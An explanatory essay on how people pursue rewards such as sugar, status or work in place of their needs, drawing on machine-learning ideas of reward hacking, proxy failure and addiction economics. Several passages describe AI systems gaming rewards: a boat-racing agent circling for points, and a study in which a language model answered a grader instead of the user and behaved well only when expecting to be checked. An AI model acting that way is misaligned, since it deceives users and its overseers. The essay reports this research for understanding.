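# Human reward hacking: how people pursue sugar, status and busyness in place of what they need

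## What it means for a person to hack a reward

A person hacks a reward when they pursue a rewarding signal, such as a sweet taste, other people's esteem or a rising score, in a way that does not provide what usually comes with it. The term "reward hacking" comes from machine learning, where it describes programs that collect points without doing the job the points are meant to reward.

A person who misses lunch eats two chocolate bars at four o'clock. The bars taste good and the hunger goes away for a while, but they supply energy with little of the protein, fibre and vitamins that a meal would have provided. By evening the person has no appetite for dinner and wishes they had eaten properly at noon.

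OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case in a machine. A program learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, by reinforcement learning, which means it tried things out and repeated whatever raised a numerical reward. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. OpenAI's researchers used the score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats, went the wrong way round the track and never finished the race, yet the program's score averaged about 20 percent higher than human players' scores.

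### The terms

A *reward* is a signal, felt or not, that makes a person more likely to repeat the behaviour that came before it, such as sweetness or a point on a scoreboard. A *need* is whatever the person would, on reflection, want the behaviour to secure, such as health, belonging or rest. Needs in this sense include more than biological necessities, since people can live a long time without belonging anywhere.

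A *proxy* is something easier to sense or measure that stands in for a need or goal and guides behaviour. The tongue, for example, can detect sugar but not nourishment itself. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth, gives the examples of test scores for education, step counts for health and citation counts for good research. Neth grants that proxies help people make decisions when the real value is too complicated to measure. But using a proxy to guide behaviour can make it diverge from the goal, which Neth calls *proxy failure* and which happens only under certain conditions.

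*Reward hacking* is gaining a reward by a route that fails to deliver what the reward stands for. *Specification gaming* is a related term, used mostly for machines. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, engineers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, not the learning algorithm, which found behaviour that earned the reward. The chocolate bar example is similar, since the eater's sense of taste is working normally.

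The term "specification gaming" has also been applied to people, such as a student who copies homework to get the right answers. It fits best where somebody has set a task or written a rule. Nobody wrote an objective for our craving for sugar, so "reward hacking" is a better general name.

An observer cannot identify a hack from behaviour alone. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* explains that, in one common sense, the term describes a relation among a model, the reward that shaped it in training, and the reward its developers really wanted. If the developers had wanted a boat that hit targets, the circling boat would have been doing what they wanted. In the human case, the relation is among a person, a reward and a need, and an observer who sees only someone reaching into a biscuit tin knows too little about any of them.

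*Reward-seeking* means reasoning about what will earn reward and acting on the answer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies it in language models. The paper calls a model reward-seeking when it represents whoever or whatever grades it and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. In one test, a user asked a model for a random odd number, while a stray block of data appeared to show a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

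Reward-seeking and reward hacking can each occur without the other. A model may skip difficult software tests out of a narrow trained habit, without considering reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, puts the boat in this group because it hacked its reward with no concept of a grader. Another model may notice that it could fake a passing test, but do the work properly because it expects a grader to catch the trick. This model seeks reward without hacking it, though Meinke worries that such good behaviour lasts only as long as the model expects someone to check.

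The distinction between hacking a reward and seeking it also applies to people. A small child who fills up on sweets before dinner hacks a reward without seeking it, so people can hack rewards without planning to or even thinking about rewards. A student who would happily copy an essay, but writes it because the teacher checks for copying, seeks marks without hacking them. If the teacher stops checking and the student starts copying, the student both seeks marks and hacks them.

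### A test for the human case

OpenAI's researchers could say what they had wanted from the boat. A person has no designer to consult, and the standard has to come from somewhere else. A workable test takes it from the person. Someone hacks a reward when three things hold:

1. The reward normally tracks a need.
2. The person raises the reward without serving the need.
3. The person would, on reflection, prefer the need served.

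A reward can be hacked only if it normally tracks something, so pursuing a signal that never meant anything doesn't count. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, uses a similar idea to define reward hacking in AI systems: pursuing a proxy that works within a familiar range of behaviour makes the system do worse at its true objective outside that range. In people, the link between a reward and what it tracks can be inborn, as with sweetness, or learned, as with school marks. The link can also be imperfect, as with praise, which often goes to the wrong person but still gives people some idea of where they stand.

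Raising the reward without serving the need is often a matter of degree. The chocolate bars supply energy, and a person who had run out of energy on a mountain would be right to eat them. They fail as a substitute for lunch because lunch is supposed to do more than supply energy.

The definition relies most on the appeal to reflection, which is also its easiest part to attack. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and wanting to want it. Philosophy for Life's *Keith Stanovich and The Robot's Rebellion* explains the distinction with a heroin addict who prefers to take heroin but, after thinking it over, prefers not to have that preference. Under the definition, the considered preference is the one that counts. One objection is that this preference is hypothetical, so a disapproving relative can always insist "you'd agree with me if you really thought about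 it". Another is that the definition excludes an addict who thinks it over and endorses the addiction, however badly their life is going.

Both objections have some merit. Answering the first requires evidence, and economists have developed ways to check whether a choice serves the chooser. The second is a real weakness of the definition, but letting an observer decide what other people need would be worse, because any pleasure the observer disapproved of would count as a malfunction.

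### Genes, desires and wellbeing

Many people would say that natural selection is the designer of human rewards. Page (2026) uses this metaphor in *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology*, but cautions that evolution is an impersonal process and does not want anything. The metaphor still helps explain why animals have rewards at all. Working out the reproductive consequences of every possible action would probably take more computation than any nervous system could manage.

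In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, traces how eating sugar leads to offspring. Sugary food eaten in autumn builds up fat, which carries the animal through winter so that it can mate in spring and have offspring in summer. No early brain could foresee that chain, but genes that built a brain with a liking for sugar spread anyway, because liking sugar reliably preceded having offspring. The animal only has to learn how to get more apples off the tree.

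Two gaps open up from here, and people often confuse them.

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of genes, but people want other things. In *Against Nature*, Pinker argues that human goals concern health, lovers, children and friends, and that the goals of genes are a metaphor, not anyone's hidden motive. Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, draw the same distinction in terms of decision theory. Evolutionary adaptation optimises at the level of the genes, while instrumental rationality, which means getting what one wants given what one believes, optimises at the level of the person. In *The Robot's Rebellion*, the psychologist Keith Stanovich borrows Richard Dawkins's terms for the two levels, calling genes "replicators" and people the "vehicles" that carry them.

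The other gap is between what a person desires and what makes that person's life go well. For example, someone can badly want a promotion, get it, and have a worse life as a result. This gap can be described without referring to genes.

Contraception is a case where what people desire differs from what spreads their genes, but not from what is good for them. Sex is pleasurable because, for most of human history, the pleasure led to children. A couple using contraception gets the pleasure and prevents the children. If evolution were a designer, this would defeat its purpose just as the circling boat defeated its engineers' purpose. A review of Stanovich's book in Prospect describes such couples as pursuing their own goal while frustrating the one the genes "meant" sex to serve. But the couple do not wish, on reflection, that they had conceived. They wanted pleasure and closeness and got both,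 so they have not hacked a reward in the sense of the test.

Pinker lists behaviour that makes no sense as a way to spread genes, including contraception, adopting unrelated children, vows of celibacy, and going without food to buy heroin. These all look like the same kind of failure if the measure is spreading genes, but adoption and heroin are very different for the people involved. A person can also spread his genes successfully and be worse off for it, like a man whose restless affairs leave him with nine children and a life he would never choose again.

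### Hard cases

A dessert at the end of a good dinner is not a hack, because the diner has already eaten and wants the dessert for its pleasure. In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky writes that he likes chocolate but wishes it were less harmful, and that he would accept a redesigned chocolate or a redesigned metabolism. A person with that attitude accepts some harm for a pleasure they endorse. Someone who eats dessert every night in place of dinner, and keeps resolving to stop, is closer to hacking a reward.

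Similarly, a hobby isn't reward hacking just because it has no practical use. Suppose someone spends four hundred hours building a model cathedral out of matchsticks. The satisfaction of mastery may normally track useful skill, and this person may have found a way to get it while producing nothing anybody needs. But if the builder, when asked, doesn't wish they had spent the time on something useful, they aren't hacking a reward. A builder who took up the hobby to put off looking for work, and knows it, would be.

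Harm that comes from ignorance is usually the result of simple error, not reward hacking. Suppose a villager drinks from a well without knowing that the water contains arsenic. Thirst tracks the body's need for water, and the water meets that need, but it also contains a poison the villager can't sense. A villager who learns about the arsenic and has another well will stop drinking from the first. People often keep pursuing a hacked reward even after they learn that it doesn't give them what they need, because the signal still attracts them. This persistence is evidence of hacking but not part of its definition. Error and hacking can also occur together. When a parent gives a child sweetened drinks in the belief that they are nourishing, the parent is mistaken and the child's palate is following a misleading signal.

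*Weakness of will* means acting against one's own better judgement. Reward hacking concerns the relation between a signal and a need, so either can occur without the other. A runner who resolved to train at six but stays in bed is weak-willed. If the runner was short of sleep, though, this is not hacking, because the comfortable bed also provided the rest the runner needed. The person with the chocolate bars may have felt no conflict at four o'clock and regretted the choice only later, which would be hacking without weakness of will.

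Binge-watching is harder to classify. The essay *Evaluation avoidance* describes a viewer who ought to be doing a tax return. The series occupies the part of the mind that would otherwise think "I am wasting my time", so the bad feeling never arises. The essay distinguishes this from standard reward hacking, for which its human example is heroin, because the viewer has switched off an unpleasant evaluation rather than faked a pleasant one. That describes the mechanism fairly, but relief from a bad feeling also makes behaviour more likely to recur, as the essay observes when it calls the avoidance self-reinforcing. Relief normally comes from dealing with the problem. Here the viewer gets relief while the tax return remains undone, and would rather it were done, so the case meets all three conditions.

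Some people enjoy things that others dislike, such as loud motorbikes, reality television and competitive eating. An odd route to satisfaction is not enough to show that someone is hacking a reward. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block on the same spectrum as Move 37, the move with which the program AlphaGo astonished human experts in its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and concede that they have no objective way to tell unwelcome surprises from brilliant ones. The difference depends on what the designer wanted. Likewise, whether riding a loud motorbike is a reward hack depends on what the rider wants, not on what the neighbours think of the noise.

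### Old tastes in new surroundings

*Evolutionary mismatch* is the usual explanation of why human rewards no longer track what they once did. A trait spreads because it works in one environment, but the environment then changes faster than the trait can, and the trait produces different results. Ahlstrom et al. (2016) write that foragers spent a lot of energy and that energy-dense food was scarce and uncertain, which "likely led" to a preference for fat and sugar and to a capacity to store the surplus as body fat. Pinker likewise says that before there was a sugar bowl on every table, nobody could get too much sweet, salty and fatty food.

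A more specific idea is the *supernormal stimulus*, an exaggerated version of a natural cue that draws a stronger response than the original. The biologist Niko Tinbergen demonstrated it in the mid-twentieth century. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at a red spot on the parent's yellow bill. Tinbergen found that they pecked more at a red knitting needle with three white bands painted round it than at an accurate model of a parent's head. He also found that some small songbirds preferred a bright blue dummy egg with black polka dots to their own pale, speckled eggs, even though the dummy was so large that they kept sliding off it.

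The chicks respond to a few features, such as redness and contrast, rather than to the parent as a whole. No real gull ever had a bill like that needle, so natural selection never set an upper limit on the response.

Popular accounts overstate how certain it is that human pleasures work like this. Yudkowsky calls ice cream a superstimulus with more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment. But honey, which foragers gather, has several times as much sugar by weight as ice cream. The combination of sugar and fat may well be new, and so is a ready supply of it, but those are separate claims that need their own evidence.

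Writers on mismatch tend to claim more here than their evidence supports. Chang and Durante (2022), in *Why consumers have everything but happiness*, extend the idea from food to housing and social life. They argue that human brains developed in groups of 50 to 100 people, so people still react to every stranger's opinion as if their survival depended on it, which makes them anxious in a world full of strangers. They cite a rise of more than 50 percent in adolescent depression since digital commerce took off, and suggest mismatch as the underlying cause. They call this speculation in their introduction, but their conclusion states without qualification that mismatch is "making modern consumers sad and sick". Human brains were the same in 2004, before the rise, so their ancient origin alone can't explain it. Their proposal that digital life widened the mismatch needs evidence from studies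 of digital life.

A plausible evolutionary story gives at most a reason to think that a reward once tracked something people needed. It isn't evidence of present harm, because it can't show that the reward no longer tracks that need, or that anyone minds. Pinker explains drugs, junk food, films, careerism and contraception by the same mismatch between Stone Age minds and modern surroundings, and the explanation fits watching a film as well as it fits injecting heroin. We have to study the people who do these things to learn which of them leave people worse off.

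## When pursuing a proxy lowers what it stood for

Pursuing a reward can separate it from the need it tracks, just as new surroundings can. People who gain something by producing a signal tend to find easy ways to produce it, which may do nothing for the need.

The standard example is a rat bounty in Hanoi. In the spring of 1902, French colonial officials there feared bubonic plague and paid rat catchers for every dead rat. Deliveries rose exponentially over the next few months, yet the rat population underground seemed unaffected. When the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, the officials asked for tails instead and offered the general public one cent for each. Soon live rats without tails were running around the city, perhaps because catchers had released them to breed, and some residents were farming rats. When the city ended the scheme, the farmers released their now worthless rats and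 the rat population surged.

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) takes this story from the historian Michael Vann and uses it to illustrate *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it is made a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975. The law is too strong if taken literally, since many measures stay useful after people start aiming at them. John and colleagues defend the weaker claim that rewarding a proxy creates pressure for it to drift away from the goal. Neth takes from them the term "proxy failure", which covers partial divergence as well as collapse.

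### Regulator, goal, agent and proxy

John and colleagues describe all such cases with four terms. A *regulator* pursues a *goal* by rewarding or selecting *agents* according to some output of theirs, the *proxy*. In Hanoi, the officials were the regulator, fewer rats was the goal, the residents were the agents and rat tails were the proxy.

The officials could hardly have avoided using a proxy. Nobody could keep a running count of the rats in the sewers, and a count wouldn't have shown which resident had earned the money. John and colleagues call this a limit of legibility. Prediction is also limited. To design a bounty without loopholes, the officials would have had to foresee everything residents might do to collect it. Finally, a regulator has to make choices, and making them consistently means ranking unlike things on a single scale. Someone deciding how to spend an evening has the same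 problems. They can't observe their health directly or foresee how one evening will affect it, but they still have to choose between a run, a nap and a phone call to their sister.

According to John and colleagues, the pressure towards failure arises under two conditions. The proxy must have consequences for the agents, and the agents must be able to raise it without serving the goal. Killing a rat and handing in its tail served the officials' goal and earned a cent. Sealing a grain store would have served the goal but earned nothing, while breeding rats earned money and made the infestation worse, so residents had a reason to move their effort from grain stores to breeding. John and colleagues suggest that such bypasses often take less effort than the honest route and that complicated systems contain more of them, though they say this link with complexity still needs rigorous testing.

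Other forces can limit the pressure. A company that rewards its staff for the wrong thing loses money, so its managers have a reason to notice. Inflated grades can still carry some information about students. Employers can also make the reward smaller. The manufacturer Lincoln Electric once paid its typists by the keystroke, and some apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key. Economists who model pay repeatedly find that the easier a measure is to distort, the less pay an employer should tie to it, which helps explain why so many firms pay a fixed wage.

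### The same failure inside one brain

The rat farmers of Hanoi acted deliberately, but John and colleagues argue that proxy failure can happen without anyone intending it. They apply the framework to habits and addiction.

In their account, the regulator is the brain circuitry that sets priorities among behaviours. The agents are neural representations of possible actions, such as walking to the vending machine or making a sandwich, which compete for limited attention, time and energy. When an action brings an unexpected reward, a burst of dopamine, one of the brain's proxies for value, strengthens the connections that led to it. These representations can't plan or cheat, but if chocolate produces a stronger signal than a sandwich, the vending machine habit will grow whether or not it feeds the person properly. Many addictive drugs act on the dopamine signal directly. Repeated use also dulls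 the brain's response to dopamine, so the user needs more of the drug and other activities lose their appeal.

John and colleagues say the account works whether the goal is biological fitness or the person's wellbeing, but the choice affects how some cases, such as contraception, are classified. A broken proxy is also not always a failure. People who drink diet cola deliberately choose sweetness without the energy. John and colleagues call this "proxy appropriation", where a lower-level failure serves a higher-level goal.

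Two of the commentaries published with John and colleagues' article bear on whether a single brain resembles Hanoi. George Ainslie, a psychiatrist, points out that addictions and sensible habits run on the same reward process, so the presence of reward can't distinguish them. He proposes instead that a reward has hijacked someone when the preference it produces is only temporary. This test comes close to asking what the person would want on reflection, and it has the same weakness, because an addict whose preference never wavers would not count as hijacked.

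The psychologist Bruce Burns compares proxies with mental shortcuts. People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This proxy sometimes misleads, but it doesn't get worse with use. Burns suggests that this is because memory has no goals that conflict with those of the person deciding, whereas the residents of Hanoi wanted income more than they wanted fewer rats. If so, most proxies inside one person's head shouldn't get worse with use either. But a conflict of goals may not be necessary for a proxy to get worse. Nothing in the brain rewards memory for making examples easy to recall, so this shortcut lacks the feedback that John and colleagues require. Sweetness does reinforce the behaviour that produced it, and that could be enough to build a bad habit.

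### A model with a budget

The framework explains why a proxy might drift from its goal but not when the drift does harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of when it does harm in machines, and Neth generalises the model to anyone who pursues a proxy.

The model describes the state of the world by *n* features, each with a lowest possible value, or floor. True utility depends on all *n* features and the proxy on only some of them. Every feature uses up limited resources, so past a certain point a person can raise one feature only by lowering another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if someone keeps improving the proxy and settles at a final state, every feature the proxy leaves out ends up at its floor.

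The proof is by contradiction. If some omitted feature, such as rest, were still above its floor at the final state, lowering it slightly would free resources without changing the proxy. Spending those resources on a feature the proxy does include would raise the proxy, so the proxy was not yet at its maximum and the state could not have been final.

Neth gives an example with two features, *x* and *y*. Let *x* be work done and *y* be rest, in arbitrary units. Both must be at least 0, and the resource limit is

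2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

True utility is *x* + *y*, so work and rest matter equally. The limit is also symmetric in *x* and *y*, so the best point has *x* = *y*. Then 2ˣ = 10, so each is about 3.32 and the total is about 6.64.

Now suppose the person tracks only work. Work is highest when rest is 0. Since 2⁰ = 1, that leaves 2ˣ = 19, so *x* is about 4.25, and so is the total. Someone who began at (3, 3), with a total of 6, has lost about 1.75.

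One natural route from start to finish, among those the model allows, is to use up spare resources before cutting into rest. The person at (3, 3) has some slack, because 2³ + 2³ is only 16. The table shows the most work they can do at each level of rest.

| Rest | Most work possible | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

At first, pursuing work raises the total from 6 to 6.58. After that, each unit of rest given up adds less work than the one before, and the last adds only 0.08. The person's count of work done rises all the way down the table.

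If the same person starts at (2, 2), where the total is 4, they also end at 4.25, a slight gain. On the way, though, they pass through (4, 2), where the total is 6, and then lose most of that improvement. Comparing only the start and the end would make the policy look mildly successful.

Work is part of what this person cares about, whereas sweetness only tends to accompany nourishment. Neth notes that the theorem also covers proxies like sweetness, because the proof doesn't use the assumption that the proxy's features are valuable in themselves. If only *y* mattered in the example and the person pursued *x*, they would end up with nothing they valued.

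### When the end is worse than the start

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that a state with some features at their minimum may not be suboptimal. Suppose someone recovering from an illness has five hours to divide between work and rest, and an hour of rest is worth twice as much to them as an hour of work. If they track only rest, they will rest for all five hours and do no work, which is also the best use of their time.

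Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition called compactness. Roughly, it means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than any given level. Under this condition, pursuing the proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level, provided that an omitted feature can fall low enough. If rest could fall to −10 in the example, as a kind of sleep debt, work would reach at most about 4.32 and the total would be −5.68.

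Neth objects that floors may not be that low. The person who starts at (2, 2), for example, comes out ahead because rest can't fall below 0. Neth also objects that the condition excludes any measure of utility with a worst possible value, since proxies can fail even if there is a limit to how bad a life can get.

Neth offers two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds when every best achievable state keeps at least one omitted feature above its floor. The theorem then implies that a person who maximises the proxy misses the best state. *Actual Balance* is stricter and depends on the person's current state. It holds when some omitted feature is above its floor now and every achievable state with that feature at its floor would be worse than the current one. Maximising the proxy then leaves the person worse off than doing nothing. In the example, Minimal Balance holds wherever the person starts,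 because the best point includes 3.32 units of rest. Actual Balance holds for someone starting at (3, 3) but not for someone starting at (2, 2).

These conditions suit people better than compactness does because they require less measurement. Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best, and Actual Balance requires only that states can be better or worse than one another, so nobody has to score a life in units.

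Neth measures the damage in two ways. *Ideal proxy loss* is the gap in value between the best achievable state and the state that maximises the proxy. In the example it is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. *Actual proxy loss* is the gap between the starting state and the state that maximises the proxy. It is 1.75 for a person who starts at (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, for one who starts at (2, 2). A person who follows a proxy can therefore end up better off than before and still fall well short of what was possible.

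In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask the more basic question of whether a proxy could mislead at all. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if one available course of action scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. In Neth's example, work alone and the total are hackable, because (4.25, 0) scores higher than (3, 3) on work but lower on the total.

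Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom isn't hackable, although it ignores the kitchen. Simplifying is safe here as long as the rooms left out aren't together worth more than any single room counted. Giving every room one point can also go wrong. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, cleaning the first two earns more points than cleaning the third but is worth less. People can make the same mistake when they tick off two small jobs to avoid a big one.

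Safe proxies are rare under this definition. Skalse and colleagues prove that once every possible policy is allowed, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. With a finite set of policies, less trivial safe proxies always exist. They also stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Whether someone exploits it depends on what they try and how hard they try.

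### Limits on human optimisation

People rarely pursue anything as steadily as the model assumes. The proof requires that more of a counted feature always raises the proxy, which isn't true of food. A third chocolate bar is less appealing than the first, and a person who has had enough stops with time and money left over, so they have no reason to sacrifice all their other needs for food. Boredom often limits games and television in the same way.

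In John and colleagues' model, an agent's other aims also limit how far it pushes a proxy. Someone working late gets sleepy, for example, so the need for rest always has some influence on what they do. Needs that give no early signal are easier to neglect. A tooth can decay for months before it hurts. If the model applies to people, the worst losses should be in needs like this, which compete with the reward for time or money but produce no symptoms until late.

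The budget is also too simple. In the model, giving up rest always frees resources for work, but a person who stops sleeping soon can't work. Even someone who cared only about output would get some rest, though probably less than is good for them.

The theorem describes where the pursuit of a proxy ends, but not how quickly it gets there. Neth quotes Keynes's remark that "in the long run we are all dead". This limits how much the result applies to an individual, who may retire, lose interest or die long before their omitted needs reach the floor. But harm can start much earlier. In the table, the total begins to fall as soon as extra work has to come out of time for rest.

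Some AI researchers propose limiting how hard a system optimises as a safeguard against badly specified objectives. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several of these proposals. People already have a version of this safeguard in satiety, boredom and fatigue, but it protects them less against rewards that don't fill them up.

### Stopping in time

One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to hold the omitted features constant while pursuing the proxy. In the example, a person at (3, 3) who refuses to cut their rest and does as much work as possible reaches 6.58, almost the best total available. In ordinary life this means setting a bedtime before taking on more work. But people can protect only what they have thought of and can track, and proxies are most tempting where people can't do this.

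Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest updating the proxy as circumstances change, so that it always includes what matters most. Neth replies that this requires knowing how much each feature matters at every step, and someone who knew that would have little need for a proxy.

Neth's own suggestion, "chill optimization", is less demanding. A person chooses the best proxy they can think of, pursues it until things start getting worse, then stops and looks for a better one. Someone following the route in the table would stop soon after 6.58. The method doesn't guarantee an improvement, since things may get worse from the first step, but it prevents a long decline.

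It does require the person to notice the decline. They only need to know whether their life is getting better or worse, not how well it is going, but Neth concedes that even the direction can be hard to tell. The effects may come late, as when someone sleeps too little for months before feeling worse. The cause may be unclear too, because a person who feels worse after taking on more work may also have a new baby or a virus.

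People face a further difficulty because their sense of whether things are improving depends partly on how rewarding those things feel. The model treats that sense as separate from the proxy. Someone who has watched six episodes of a series and still hasn't done their tax return may sincerely believe that the evening is going well.

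## How economists test whether a choice serves the chooser

People can misjudge how well their own lives are going, so economists have looked for other evidence. One obstacle is *revealed preference*, the basic economic assumption that people's choices show what they want. By this assumption, somebody who buys cigarettes instead of groceries prefers the cigarettes. Taken strictly, it also means nobody can hack their own reward, because whatever a person chooses counts as what serves them best.

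In *It's the biology, stupid!*, a commentary on John and colleagues' article about proxy failure, Sacco (2024) objects that this reasoning lets people see the mass marketing of highly addictive products as a legitimate response to what consumers want, or even as good for them. But the assumption has a respectable purpose, because an economist who may overrule a smoker's purchase may overrule anybody's, and needs to explain when that is justified.

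### Addiction as a consistent plan

Becker and Murphy (1988) argue in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* that addiction is usually compatible with revealed preference, although it looks like an obvious counterexample. Their rational person foresees how each cigarette will affect later ones and follows a consistent plan to get the most utility (the value of an outcome to that person) over time.

In the model, utility today depends on current consumption *c* and on a stock *S* that past consumption has built up. The stock changes at the rate

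*c* − *δS*,

where *δ* is the speed at which the effects of past consumption fade. For a harmful good, a larger stock makes the person worse off. It can also make the next cigarette more attractive. A rational smoker therefore considers a "full price", which is the shop price plus the money value of the future harm.

Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now leads that person to consume more later. In a simplified version of the model, this happens when

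*a*(*σ* + 2*δ*) > *b*.

Here *a* is how much a larger stock increases the appeal of another unit, *b* is how steeply the damage mounts as the stock grows, and *σ* is how heavily the person discounts the future. A larger *σ* makes the inequality easier to satisfy, so impatient people are more prone to harmful addictions.

The model accounts for some behaviour that looks irrational, such as the abrupt way many heavy smokers quit. When smoking today and smoking tomorrow strongly reinforce each other, a plan to smoke very little tomorrow makes smoking today much less worthwhile, so someone who decides to quit does best to quit at once.

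Becker and Murphy accept that many addicts are unhappy. They write that people often become addicted after a divorce or a death, and would be even unhappier if somebody kept the drug from them. They also see no difference between smokers who say they want to quit but can't and single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, both will make the change once they find a way to raise its long-term benefits far enough above its short-term costs.

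There is good evidence that smokers look ahead. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person in the United States had fallen by 34 percent eleven years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health. In *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, the economists Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi found earlier tests of the theory fragile and devised a better one. They looked at tax rises that American states had enacted but not yet brought into force, and found that consumption fell before the price changed. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated people gave much less weight to the future.

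But a person can foresee harm and still fail to follow their plan. Gruber and Kőszegi kept Becker and Murphy's stock of past consumption and added *present bias*, an extra weight on whatever happens now. Their smoker gives today's utility a weight of 1 and utility in later periods weights of *βd*, *βd*², *βd*³ and so on, with *β* less than 1.

Suppose *β* is 0.5 and *d* is 1, and a cigarette brings 6 units of pleasure when smoked and 10 units of harm later. The day before, both lie in the future, so the smoker compares 3 with 5 and resolves not to smoke. On the day, the pleasure counts in full, so the smoker compares 6 with 5 and lights up. A Becker–Murphy smoker, for whom *β* is 1, would compare 6 with 10 on both days and not smoke.

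Becker and Murphy count a person as rational if they follow a consistent plan, so a choice can be rational in their sense and still be bad for the chooser. Their definition even includes someone who ignores the future completely, though they wonder in passing whether such a person should be called rational.

Both theories predict that smokers will buy less when the price goes up, so it is hard to tell from sales figures which theory is right. We therefore can't use those figures to determine whether smoking serves the smoker.

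### Choice and experience

In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguish two things that economists had both called utility. *Decision utility* is the weight an option carries in a person's choices. *Experienced utility* is how good or bad the outcome feels as the person lives through it. They imagine a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters, so they have the same decision utility for him despite their very different experienced utilities.

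People with normal memories can make a related mistake. In one experiment, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The other started with the same 60 seconds, then added 30 more while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15°C. When offered a choice of which trial to repeat, 69 percent chose the longer one, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. In a second experiment that repeated the test with 37 new people, 65 percent chose the longer trial.

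Kahneman and colleagues explain the result by the *peak–end rule*. People judge a past episode roughly by averaging its worst (or best) moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Most participants felt the warming, and their average pain fell from 8.5 to 4.4 on a 14-point scale over the last half minute. If their pain was never worse than 8.5, the rule gives the short trial a score of 8.5 and the long one a score of (8.5 + 4.4)/2, or 6.45. But if the pain fell steadily, the extra half minute added 30 seconds at an average of 6.45, or about 194 point-seconds of pain.

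People use the moment they remember as a proxy for the whole episode and base their choices on it. When the researchers described a long and a short trial side by side, people almost always picked the short one, so they don't prefer longer pain as such. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that the same neglect of duration affects addicts who don't regret their addiction, because brief, intense pleasures are remembered better than long stretches of mild discomfort. They offer no direct evidence for this.

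To say that a choice failed to maximise experience, one needs a way of adding experience up. Kahneman and colleagues propose measuring how a person feels at each moment, *u*(*t*), and taking the total:

*U* = ∫ *u*(*t*) d*t*.

Judging a choice by adding up how good each hour feels assumes that earlier hours affect a later hour's value only by changing how it feels, and that the order of the hours doesn't matter. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, finds philosophical problems with both assumptions. Many people would rather have a life that starts badly and improves than one with the same moments in reverse.

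Kahneman and colleagues also write that experienced utility is the right standard only where a separate value judgement makes it so. It is a better standard for a medical procedure than for a parent's decision to sit up with a sick child. Feelings are therefore evidence about whether a choice met a person's needs, but weaker evidence when the person wanted something besides feeling good.

### Cigarette taxes and smokers' happiness

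The two theories of smoking differ on how a tax affects smokers' welfare. A rational addict loses, because the tax raises the price of something they enjoy. If smoking less would have made them better off, they could have cut down without the tax. A smoker with present bias may gain, because the higher price helps them keep a resolution they would otherwise break.

In *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, Gruber and Mullainathan (2002) used surveys in which Americans since the early 1970s, and Canadians since 1985, had reported how happy they were. They estimated each person's probability of smoking from age, education, income and similar facts, then tested whether likely smokers became happier, relative to unlikely ones, when their state or province raised its cigarette tax. They did this rather than compare smokers before and after a tax rise because the tax changes who smokes.

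Each extra cent of cigarette tax lowered the share of people predicted to smoke who called themselves unhappy by 0.156 percentage points in the United States and 0.048 points in Canada. The published version, *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier*, adds that taxes on other goods had no such effect, which makes it less likely that smokers were just benefiting from how the government spent the money.

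The size of the effect is a reason for caution. On the American figures, a tax of 50 cents a pack would reduce unhappiness as much as a move from the poorest quarter of the population to the richest. Gruber and Mullainathan acknowledge that this is very large and suggest that smoking may do a great deal of damage to many smokers' lives. The effect could equally be due to something else that changed for likely smokers at the same time.

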